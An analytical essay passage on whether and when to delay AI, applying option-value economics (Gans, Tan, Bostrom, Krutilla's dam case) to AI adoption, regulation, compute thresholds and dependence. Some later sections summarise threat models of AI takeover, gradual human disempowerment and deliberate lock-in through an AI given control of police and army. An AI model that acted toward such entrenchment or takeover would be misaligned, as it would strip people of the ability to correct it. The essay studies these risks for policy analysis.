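In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questioned the assumption that time alone brings knowledge. His model has two periods, and people can discover harm only if AI is used. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. This is dependent learning, as in Freeman's objection to Arrow and Fisher.

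Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that a unit of benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 today. With a 40 percent chance of harm, using AI now leads to an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 60 percent chance that it is safe and yields 1 in the next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today. If the planner can abandon AI when it proves harmful, adopting it now is worth 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34 overall.

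For benefit b, damage d and discount factor β, full adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb)

which is 49 percent in this example. (Gans's printed formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs imply a plus.) Without any learning the limit would be b/d, or 33 percent.

When the planner cannot abandon AI, the best first step is often partial adoption. These are new calculations from Gans's payoffs:

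| Chance that AI is harmful | Adoption now, no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 30 percent, the prospect of learning more leads an optimistic planner to adopt less AI at first, because there is less to regret if adoption proves to be a mistake, but at 35 percent it leads a mildly pessimistic planner to adopt some AI in order to learn more.

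The case for early adoption weakens if researchers can discover harm without releasing the system, which Gans calls lab learning. Suppose that adoption is permanent, the chance of harm is 30 percent, and tests have a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful system during the first period. The planner should then adopt nothing until the results are in.

Gans doubts that laboratory tests can reveal all of AI's effects. Testing works well for drugs because the process under study stays much the same outside the trial, but people change their behaviour in response to AI. A short trial in schools might show that chatbots make assessment harder and discourage students, but miss the personal tuition that schools later build around them. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a test but do damage once everyone uses it.

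Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, then compared ways of regulating two competing designs when either might be harmful. Suppose a harmful design yields 10 in its first version and 20 in its second, and does damage of 15 in both. Nobody should use the first version, but the second is worth using despite the damage. Gans concluded that it can be right to put more research into a design already known to be harmful.

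In Gans's model, a ban on researching the harmful design is the worst policy because it blocks an improved version while people go on using the first. A ban on using the design is better. A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as the ban on use, because people who gain enough from an improved version can pay the tax and use it. Making users and developers pay for damage after it happens does at least as well as the tax. Gans assumes that regulators can tax only proven harm, whereas people who expect to be liable also have to consider unconfirmed harm.

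This ranking is much less certain for very large harms. If the damage in the example were 25, neither version would be worth using, and Gans accepts that bans then look better. He also assumes in the main model that damage stays constant as the technology improves. If damage grows in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, improving a harmful design can only make things worse. Liability is also limited because a firm cannot pay more than it has, so a catastrophe a thousand times larger than its assets deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it.

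### What a race does to waiting

The planner in these models has no rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. In real-options theory, waiting has value when an investment is irreversible. Tan argues that a race can eliminate this value, and that a larger potential catastrophe would not restore it.

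Let V be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss to each player if it is not safe. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. It therefore does not affect a player's choice between leading and following.

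Suppose that the winner takes the whole prize, V, deployment costs 10, the technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading beats following once V exceeds 10/0.8 = 12.5, and this threshold would be the same if each player would lose 1,000. But a player that counts its own expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe expects to gain only if V exceeds 37.5. The two players together expect to gain only if V exceeds 62.5, because a catastrophe would harm both. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose.

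Concern about safety can make this worse. If a player thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's is 70 percent safe, deploying first cuts its expected loss from catastrophe by 10. That reduction fully offsets the downside of deploying, so the player would deploy at any positive value of V.

Tan proposes making the leader privately liable for 2D if its system proves unsafe. The liability is twice D because the leader's decision exposes two players to ruin. In the example, the leader has a 20 percent chance of losing 200, an expected penalty of 40. This raises the point at which leading beats following from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for both players together.

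Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, losing 40 for certain would have the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be smaller than 2D. Tan concedes that it would still be impossibly large if D is the cost of global ruin, and he regards the rule more as a direction for policy than as a target. Sharing the prize also works, since guaranteeing the loser of the race 40 percent of it would again make the threshold 62.5.

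The argument's weakness is that Tan compares leading only with following a rival who deploys at the same level of risk. He leaves it to later research to value the option of waiting. If V is 30, a player who deploys expects to lose 6, while neither player loses anything if both hold back. Each would therefore wait if it trusted the other to wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found in a RAND model that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one. At higher values of V, however, trust is not enough. If V is 50, a player gains 10 by deploying even if the other holds back, although the two together lose 10.

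### Postponing the law instead of the technology

Option value can also support delaying AI legislation. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that a regulator, like a firm with a real option, can act now or wait until it knows more. The value of a new rule should therefore account for any flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart thinks the public would still be protected during the wait, because consumer protection law, product recalls and discrimination cases already apply to AI, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents.

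A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, supports his point about premature rules. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

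But postponing a law is different from postponing the thing it would regulate. If the Federal Power Commission had put off its decision on High Mountain Sheep, the canyon would have stayed as it was, because nobody could build the dam without a licence. AI companies generally don't need such permission. While legislators wait, schools, banks and armies keep adopting AI, and some of them may be unable to stop using it. Rinehart's argument is strongest for harms that existing law can repair afterwards.

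In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI agree that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now, but they think governments must do a great deal of work while they wait. They see a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider its benefits and dangers deeply uncertain, and expect its military uses to eventually make some regulation unavoidable. Hiring experts, setting up secure tests and writing workable legal powers takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is obvious may have no good options left.

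They want developers to report the results of safety tests to a government agency, and later to submit to independent audits. An abandoned rule from the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, more money for government testing, and better security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a foreign government has stolen the weights, delaying the release no longer keeps the model's capabilities from that government.

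The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of improving a transition this large would justify the cost. Their proposal excludes wider emergency powers, which a government could use against its opponents.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to federal laws that block state laws. In 2025 Congress considered barring the states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The ban would have been hard to reverse because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023). Winter and Bullock would wait until a federal rule exists before overriding the states. Rinehart, by contrast, sees hurried state laws as the main danger.

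The main attraction of their proposals is that they would be useful under almost any view of AI. The case for avoiding restrictions in the meantime is weaker. It relies on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society, and on the difficulty of repealing bad regulation. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also thinks that AI will probably be safe, but still keeps it out of most sectors for decades.

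### Deaths during the delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that a pause would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He therefore compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

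His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, everyone might face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33 percent.

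The 97 percent figure is based on average years of life. By that measure, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is better than a certainty of living 40, though few people would take that gamble. The figure is also based on a comparison between launching now and never launching, when people could instead wait until the system is safer. Bostrom later models delay, as well as cases in which each extra year of life counts for less.

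When safety improves over time, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about

yearly death rate × chance that a launch now would succeed

If people have an average of 40 years left to live and a constant death rate, 2.5 percent die each year. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 30 percent and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Waiting one year then lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, but deaths during that year reduce the chance of living to benefit from AI by 1.75 points, which is 2.5 percent of the 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The two effects are equal once the risk has fallen to 20 percent, which takes about four years. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. If future years count for less, the best delay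 is longer.

However, assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year and less than a third of the rate in that example. With a rate near 1 percent, to allow for an ageing population, the best delay in the example is more than ten years.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI. The criticism is fair where the starting risk is low, since Bostrom would then usually launch as soon as possible. In many other cases, Bostrom recommends developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom also leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, because a few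 years' wait matters little compared with all the lives that might follow.

### What the disagreement depends on

These results depend heavily on whether the irreversible act is adopting AI or regulating it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, without measuring it, that half the sectors using AI could not stop using it after a disaster. If the share were only a tenth, the slower technology in their example should reach every sector by about year 22 instead of year 43. A government that could quickly withdraw AI from a sector would lower that share. If the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build includes the means to remove systems already in use, it is therefore a partial substitute for the delay that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

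The value of a pause depends on how quickly knowledge arrives without deployment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster lowers the probability of one only from 20 to 19.6 percent, so a pause that short would have to produce knowledge in some other way, such as through safety research. If learning requires use, it matters how much use. In Gans's model, a trial covering a tenth of the economy would detect a harmful system only a tenth of the time. If the trial instead always revealed whether the system was harmful, it would be worth about 0.45 with permanent adoption and a 40 percent chance of harm, whereas under Gans's own assumption the planner should adopt nothing. Small trials may well reveal whether chatbots help pupils learn, but probably not how AI affects elections or wages. If a catastrophe gives no warning, use would reveal the danger only after the harm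 had occurred.

Tan's players would lose too much by waiting unless their rivals waited too, and Tan doubts that a limited disaster would change this without new rules on liability or the prize. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems improve. But if progress is sudden, the leader could quickly gain an overwhelming advantage, and an agreement would be harder to reach.

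The case for delay varies just as much between individuals. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year and loses very little from a year's delay. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone with a 20 percent chance of dying in that year should accept the delay only if it lowers a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by about 16 percentage points.

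## Which premises of the wilderness case hold for AI

The arguments for delaying AI use Arrow and Fisher's idea of waiting to learn but leave out Krutilla's earlier premises about technology and scarcity. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether those premises hold for AI. The nearest attempt is the Aldo Leopold Foundation's essay *The Land Ethic for AI*, which applies Leopold's warning that outdoor gadgets tended to replace the skills they were sold to assist. But the essay is about what people should keep doing for themselves, not Krutilla's premises. In the comparison that follows, the spread of AI takes the place of the dam, and whatever society would lose by it takes the place of the canyon.

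### AI is the technology that improves

Krutilla expected the dam to lose value because other sources of electricity kept getting cheaper. A single AI model loses value in much the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of its Claude models, Fable 5. A log kept by the programmer Willison (2026) shows requests to it failing, with a recommendation to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Holding back one model does users fairly little harm if another is nearly as good, just as people still had electricity when one dam was left unbuilt.

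The premise that the benefits of development fall over time fails for AI as a whole, because AI is itself the technology that is improving. The dam was worth building immediately or not at all, because its benefits would only fall. If AI's benefits grow faster than the value of what it displaces, a planner who knows both trends will never want less AI later than now. Irreversibility then does not constrain the planner, who only has to decide when to start.

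Delaying a project can be better even when its benefits exceed its cost. Suppose a project costs 100 and would yield a benefit of 8 in its first year if built now, and that the yearly benefit available grows by 5 percent a year whether or not the project has been built. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the benefits have a present value of 200, twice the cost. But waiting a year saves 9 in interest and gives up only 8 in benefits, so the planner should wait about three years, until the yearly benefit exceeds 9. Growth in benefits can therefore justify postponing a use of AI, but giving it up permanently would be justified only if the value of what AI displaces grew even faster.

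The cost of building AI is also falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to F, the number of operations its developer used to train it:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much extra computing power raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6. Estimates of the factor ranged widely, from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, largely because k was estimated from only three families of models.

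At the central rate, a training run that costs $60 million today would cost $10 million in a year. Waiting saves about $51 million in present value at a 9 percent discount rate, so the developer should train now only if a year's use of the model is worth more than that. A society that pauses can also build the same systems later for much less, which makes the option to develop later more valuable than it was for the dam.

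The same progress makes a pause harder to maintain. A developer with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's best model could match that model in about two and a half years at the central estimate of the rate of progress, or in 14 months at the highest estimate. A freeze on computing power would not stop the leading developers either. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half the recent pace of 0.55.

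In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic had earlier supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

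This is a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, gives the example of Plan A, an international plan under which developers could publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing centre large enough to use them. If dangerous training runs need less computing power than expected, unmonitored centres may soon be large enough for them. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

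Smaller developers may also gain less from new algorithms than the sixfold figure implies. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group working in secret on modest hardware would then need more than two and a half years to catch up.

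One way around the problem is to limit results instead of computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers couldn't use better algorithms to get around a limit on loss. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could keep improving its models at that stage.

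AI also speeds up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

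labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI quadruples researchers' output while computing power stays fixed, progress roughly doubles, but it quadruples if computing power quadruples too. Limits on research computing could therefore slow AI progress considerably, even if nobody can stop ideas from spreading.

Algorithmic progress can help or hurt the case for waiting, depending on who waits. A group of governments that controlled nearly all large computing centres would gain from this progress, because they could build the same systems more cheaply later. A single company or country would mostly lose, because others would catch up during its pause.

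### What would take the canyon's place

Growth in the canyon's value decided the result of the Hells Canyon calculation. If AI raised the growth of produced goods from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, the relative value of anything in fixed supply would rise by 20 percent a year instead of 4. The premise of growing value would therefore strongly favor preservation if AI leaves something valuable in fixed supply and cannot imitate it.

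The premises seem to hold most clearly for undisturbed places. AI can't make another Hells Canyon, and it may make the goods that compete for land easier to produce elsewhere. In AI 2040, a scenario of a managed transition to advanced AI, industry has withdrawn into special zones by 2036, and many people have moved into tall complexes surrounded by nature. The other 99 percent of the world in the scenario, including Paris and Yosemite, has become historic and nature preserves. Today, about 18 percent of the world is under some form of protection.

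A forum writer doubts this outcome in *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*. If people leave because their jobs have gone, buildings will collapse, and parks will lose the workers who maintain paths and monitor wildlife. If governments plan the preserves, someone has to decide which neighbourhood becomes a warehouse and what happens to residents who refuse to move. A market would probably conserve the places that rich communities care about. The writer also doubts that AI could do the work alone, because much local knowledge of how to look after a place has never been written down.

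Commenters replied that AI could probably take over the upkeep, and that machines would need well under 1 percent of the planet's surface. If so, leaving most wild land alone would cost very little. But it would still not happen automatically, because landowners can charge tourists but not people who benefit from clean air or merely want the preserves to exist. The scenario does not explain which of these purposes the preserves serve. Expanding the preserves also would not create a second Yosemite, so with the many more visitors the scenario predicts, the most famous places would have to ration entry, as the Grand Canyon already does.

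The rising relative value of wilderness also depends on who receives the income from AI. Krutilla assumed that growth would make ordinary people richer and so more willing to pay for wild places. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AI replaces most workers, households could lose much of their purchasing power while the economy grows. People might then care about a canyon as much as ever but be unable to outbid a mining company run by AI.

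AI systems might want to keep wild places for their own reasons. Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep* (2018) argues that data become more valuable to those who can make better use of them, as oil did when people learned to run engines on it. A very intelligent machine might therefore value the information in living species. This gives it some reason to keep species, but a weaker one to keep a landscape once machines have recorded it.

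Human-made goods are a harder case. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many hours of players' work as it did in Mozart's time, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods. Baumol's argument is close to Krutilla's second premise, but it assumes that no machine can play the quartet acceptably. People still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s, so some demand depends on a person doing the work. It is less clear whether customers will care that a person does their accounting.

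The supply of human-made goods isn't fixed either, because workers who lose other jobs can start making them. Suppose produced goods grow at 10 percent a year and human services at 3 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the relative value of a human service rises by 14 percent a year, and such services become a larger part of the economy. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by only 3.5 percent. The total value of human services then grows by 6.5 percent a year, more slowly than produced goods, so human work becomes a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete in art, decision-making and even companionship, which suggests the higher elasticity. Nobody has good evidence yet of what people will buy from one another when machines can make nearly everything.

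Skills and institutions need constant use to survive, whereas a canyon stays wild if people ignore it. A profession that nobody practises dies out within a generation, so the supply of skills and institutions could shrink just as their value rises. AI can already substitute for much of what a skilled person does. People who want only a correct translation lose little when nobody learns the language, but software can't replace the ability to speak it for those who value that ability.

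Similarly, an AI administration might provide safe streets and fair courts, but it could not give citizens the experience of governing themselves, for much the same reason that Elliot's perfect copy could not be the promised Vermeer. We don't know whether people would pay more for that experience as they grew richer, and surveys of willingness to pay are a strange way to find out, since they give richer citizens more weight.

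AI could also change what people want. Krieger suggested in the 1970s that governments could teach people to enjoy cheap environments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers technologies that would let people choose their own preferences and those of later generations. A society with these technologies could make artificial canyons a perfect substitute for real ones by changing people's tastes. The relative value of real canyons would then stop rising, even if no one had preserved any.

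On this evidence, the premise of rising relative value holds for wild places as long as people keep a fair share of the income. The premise is plausible but unmeasured for self-government, and it may well be false for human-made goods.

Krutilla's two claims about what to count carry over more easily, since neither depends on a forecast. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages but doesn't pay for any loss of public influence that follows when thousands of companies do the same. People who would pay to keep human institutions in charge have no way to buy that outcome, just as people who valued Hells Canyon could not pay the power companies to preserve it. A study that counted only the savings would omit these losses and so favour adoption, as early studies did with dams.

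### Hosted models and published weights

Whether AI deployment can be undone depends largely on where the model runs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign person access to them, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got a reply just before 6:58 that evening, Pacific time, and an error message a minute later.

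The government reversed its order almost as quickly. On 26 June it let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the order four days later, and by 1 July Fable 5 was open to the public again, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both the release and the withdrawal had proved reversible in less than three weeks, whereas removing the Elwha dams took more than two decades.

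This was an easy test, however, because the models were new, so few users could have come to depend on them, and an older model remained available. Switching off access also leaves earlier effects in place. Anyone who had used Mythos 5 to find a software flaw still knew about it. Withdrawals may also become harder if customers learn from them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the order as a warning against building on American AI. Customers who heed that warning may choose models they can download, which no government can switch off remotely.

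Downloadable models are the closest match in AI to Krutilla's third premise. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but once it publishes them it cannot get the copies back. Governments still have some means of control, which Khawam calls chokepoints, but these have to act on something other than the published files. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating downloadable models.

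The harm from published weights can still fade. A model that is dangerous because it finds flaws in software becomes less so as people repair them, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better defences may take many years. Permanence is therefore a strong reason to delay publishing a model that could help make such weapons, and a weaker one when repairs are quick.

### Dependence on AI

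A society can keep the power to switch off its AI and lose the ability to live without it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a standard formula for technological lock-in to show how this could happen. The value to one person of handing work to AI is

U = P(n)/C + r × n

where n is the share of people who do so, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the advantage of working the same way as others. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the results.

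This example of the trap uses invented numbers. Suppose that unaided work has a quality of 10 and takes 2 units of effort, that delegated work takes 1 unit, and that r is 2. The quality of delegated work starts at 8 and falls steadily as more people delegate, reaching 4 when everyone does. At first everyone works unaided and gets 10/2 + 2 = 7. The first person to delegate gets 8. Delegating always yields 1 more than working unaided, so others follow until everyone has switched and each person gets 4 + 2 = 6. They would all prefer the original 7, but anyone who goes back to unaided work alone gets 5.

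People could escape by agreeing to go back together, provided they can still do the work. If lack of practice has cut the quality of unaided work from 10 to 6, returning together yields only 6/2 + 2 = 5 until they relearn it. Like a river whose salmon survive only in a hatchery, the old way of working can then be restored, but slowly and with more effort for every year of disuse.

Governments could fall into a similar trap. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes public agencies that react to one crisis after another until the experts who forecast distant risks give up and leave. Once an agency's competence falls below some level, rebuilding it would cost more than relying on AI, so a government that weighs only near-term costs would not rebuild it. These models show how dependence could become irreversible in the economists' sense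 of costing too much to undo, but not when. Dependence is cheap to reverse early on, which favours keeping the ability to work without AI from the beginning, for example by having some staff continue to do the work themselves.

### Lock-in and gradual disempowerment

Lock-in is a state of society that persists because it prevents its own correction, which a dam doesn't do. Idaho Power's dams have lasted more than sixty years, but nothing in their operation stops people from campaigning to remove them.

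Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could produce such a state without any sudden seizure of power. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because both need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work, employers no longer have to satisfy workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, which removes further obstacles to replacing people. Anyone who resists loses out to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

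Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The spread of AI could therefore stall, split between countries or reverse.

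The objection is a good one against treating disempowerment as the likely result of present trends, but it is less effective against the claim that disempowerment would be irreversible. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because companies need customers. If AI removes those needs, people have to resist before the change is far advanced. Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong about how often people would let things go that far and still be right that people could not easily recover afterwards.

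Lock-in could also be deliberate. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI system with the goal of enforcing the constitution and give that system control of the police and the army. It would also store copies of the system in several places and periodically run an original copy to check that the working systems had not drifted from their purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that countries might bind themselves to threats they could never withdraw, such as automatic retaliation for an attack.

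History offers few examples of anything so permanent. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes this objection seriously. It replies that rulers have so far died, failed to control what their successors believed, and been surprised by new inventions and foreign rivals, and that advanced AI might remove each of these limits. The essay's estimate, which is a judgment nobody has a way to check, is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could turn out to be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

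Lock-in would fit Arrow and Fisher's argument less well than a flooded canyon does. In their model, the planner later discovers the mistake but cannot repair it. A locked-in society might never discover the mistake, because its people would have no means of questioning the arrangement or because earlier rulers had designed them to approve of it. Uncertainty about what later generations will want is a reason to wait only if those generations will form their own wishes.

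Permanent protection carries the same danger. An AI-enforced treaty that banned advanced AI forever could not be corrected, and it would deny later generations any cures or wealth that AI might have brought. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A moratorium that expires unless governments renew it resembles the Senate's first Hells Canyon bill, which postponed the decision.

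### Would this have delayed the industrial revolution?

Opponents of delaying AI object that the irreversibility argument seems to reduce to a rule that society should postpone every large change, since all actions are irreversible to some degree and large changes are more so than small ones. In 1780 that rule would have postponed the industrial revolution, and with it most of the material and social progress of the next two centuries. They conclude that a rule that would have been so harmful in the most important past case deserves little trust in the case of AI.

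Defenders of delay reply that ten more years without steam engines would have taught people in the eighteenth century almost nothing, because they had no science of climate and little idea of what factories would do to cities. Quasi-option value is zero when no useful information will arrive. Researchers can study AI systems before companies release them, so a pause in AI could produce useful information, though how much is uncertain. Defenders add that a good outcome does not show that the risk was wise to take.

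Another difference is that the industrial revolution happened piecemeal, so nobody had to choose between a complete industrial society and none. Mills and railways spread over more than a century, and countries that industrialised late could copy Britain's machines and avoid some of its mistakes. AI may allow similar learning if it spreads one industry at a time, but it is spreading much faster than mills and railways did.

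Some defenders go further and argue that raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 percentage points matters more than reaching it ten years sooner. Whether it does depends heavily on the discount rate. If the chance rises from 50 to 52 percent, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.4 percent a year. At 2 percent, the delay cuts the future's present value by 18 percent, and the chance would have to rise to 61 percent to compensate. At the 9 percent used for Hells Canyon, even raising the chance from 50 percent to certainty would not be enough.

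The objection is valid against a general rule of delaying large changes. It is not valid against Arrow and Fisher's narrower argument, which applies only when a loss would be hard to replace, there is real uncertainty, and information will come in time. The industrial revolution did not meet the last condition, so their argument would not have justified postponing it.

### What the dam case took for granted

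Krutilla could take several facts about Hells Canyon for granted, which made his analysis easier. One was that a single body, the Federal Power Commission, decided whether a private company could build there. The United States has no such clear authority for AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to submit models for testing before release but, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, ruled out any compulsory licence. Ten days later, the order against Anthropic in effect imposed one. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called that order a "standardless export letter". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that by October the government still had not published its testing framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

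Even a well-drafted licence would come late, because a developer trains a model before asking about release, whereas a dam needs permission before it is built. Chatham House notes that blocking release does nothing to slow development. An American licence also can't stop a foreign developer, but nobody could build the High Mountain Sheep dam from abroad.

The canyon was also a bounded site. A dam there would have flooded 58 miles of one river, and people could have compared the result with rivers that stayed wild. AI reaches most countries and occupations at once, so there may be no untouched society left to compare with or to help rebuild what others have lost. Governments can restore some boundaries by keeping AI out of sectors such as courts or the control of weapons. This works better for harms that stay within a sector than for harms that spread, such as a computer virus written by an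 AI model.

The economists also knew the alternative to the dam, a steam plant of identical output, although they misjudged how its cost would change. The alternative to fast AI development is harder to specify. If it is the same AI ten years later, waiting means losing ten years of benefits. If it is AI built by a less careful rival, waiting may bring no safety. If it is a world that never develops AI, the loss could include most of the next century's medical and economic progress. Estimates of the loss from a pause differ mainly because people assume different alternatives.

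Finally, a society that pauses AI keeps changing while people decide, unlike an undammed canyon. Algorithms improve and rivals continue their work unless the pause covers them too. The things worth preserving may also decline in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop acquiring a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who expects AI to replace translators may never learn a language, even if that AI never arrives. Jedlička similarly thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology does, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A long pause would therefore have to include spending on training and public institutions, or there would be less left to protect when it ended.
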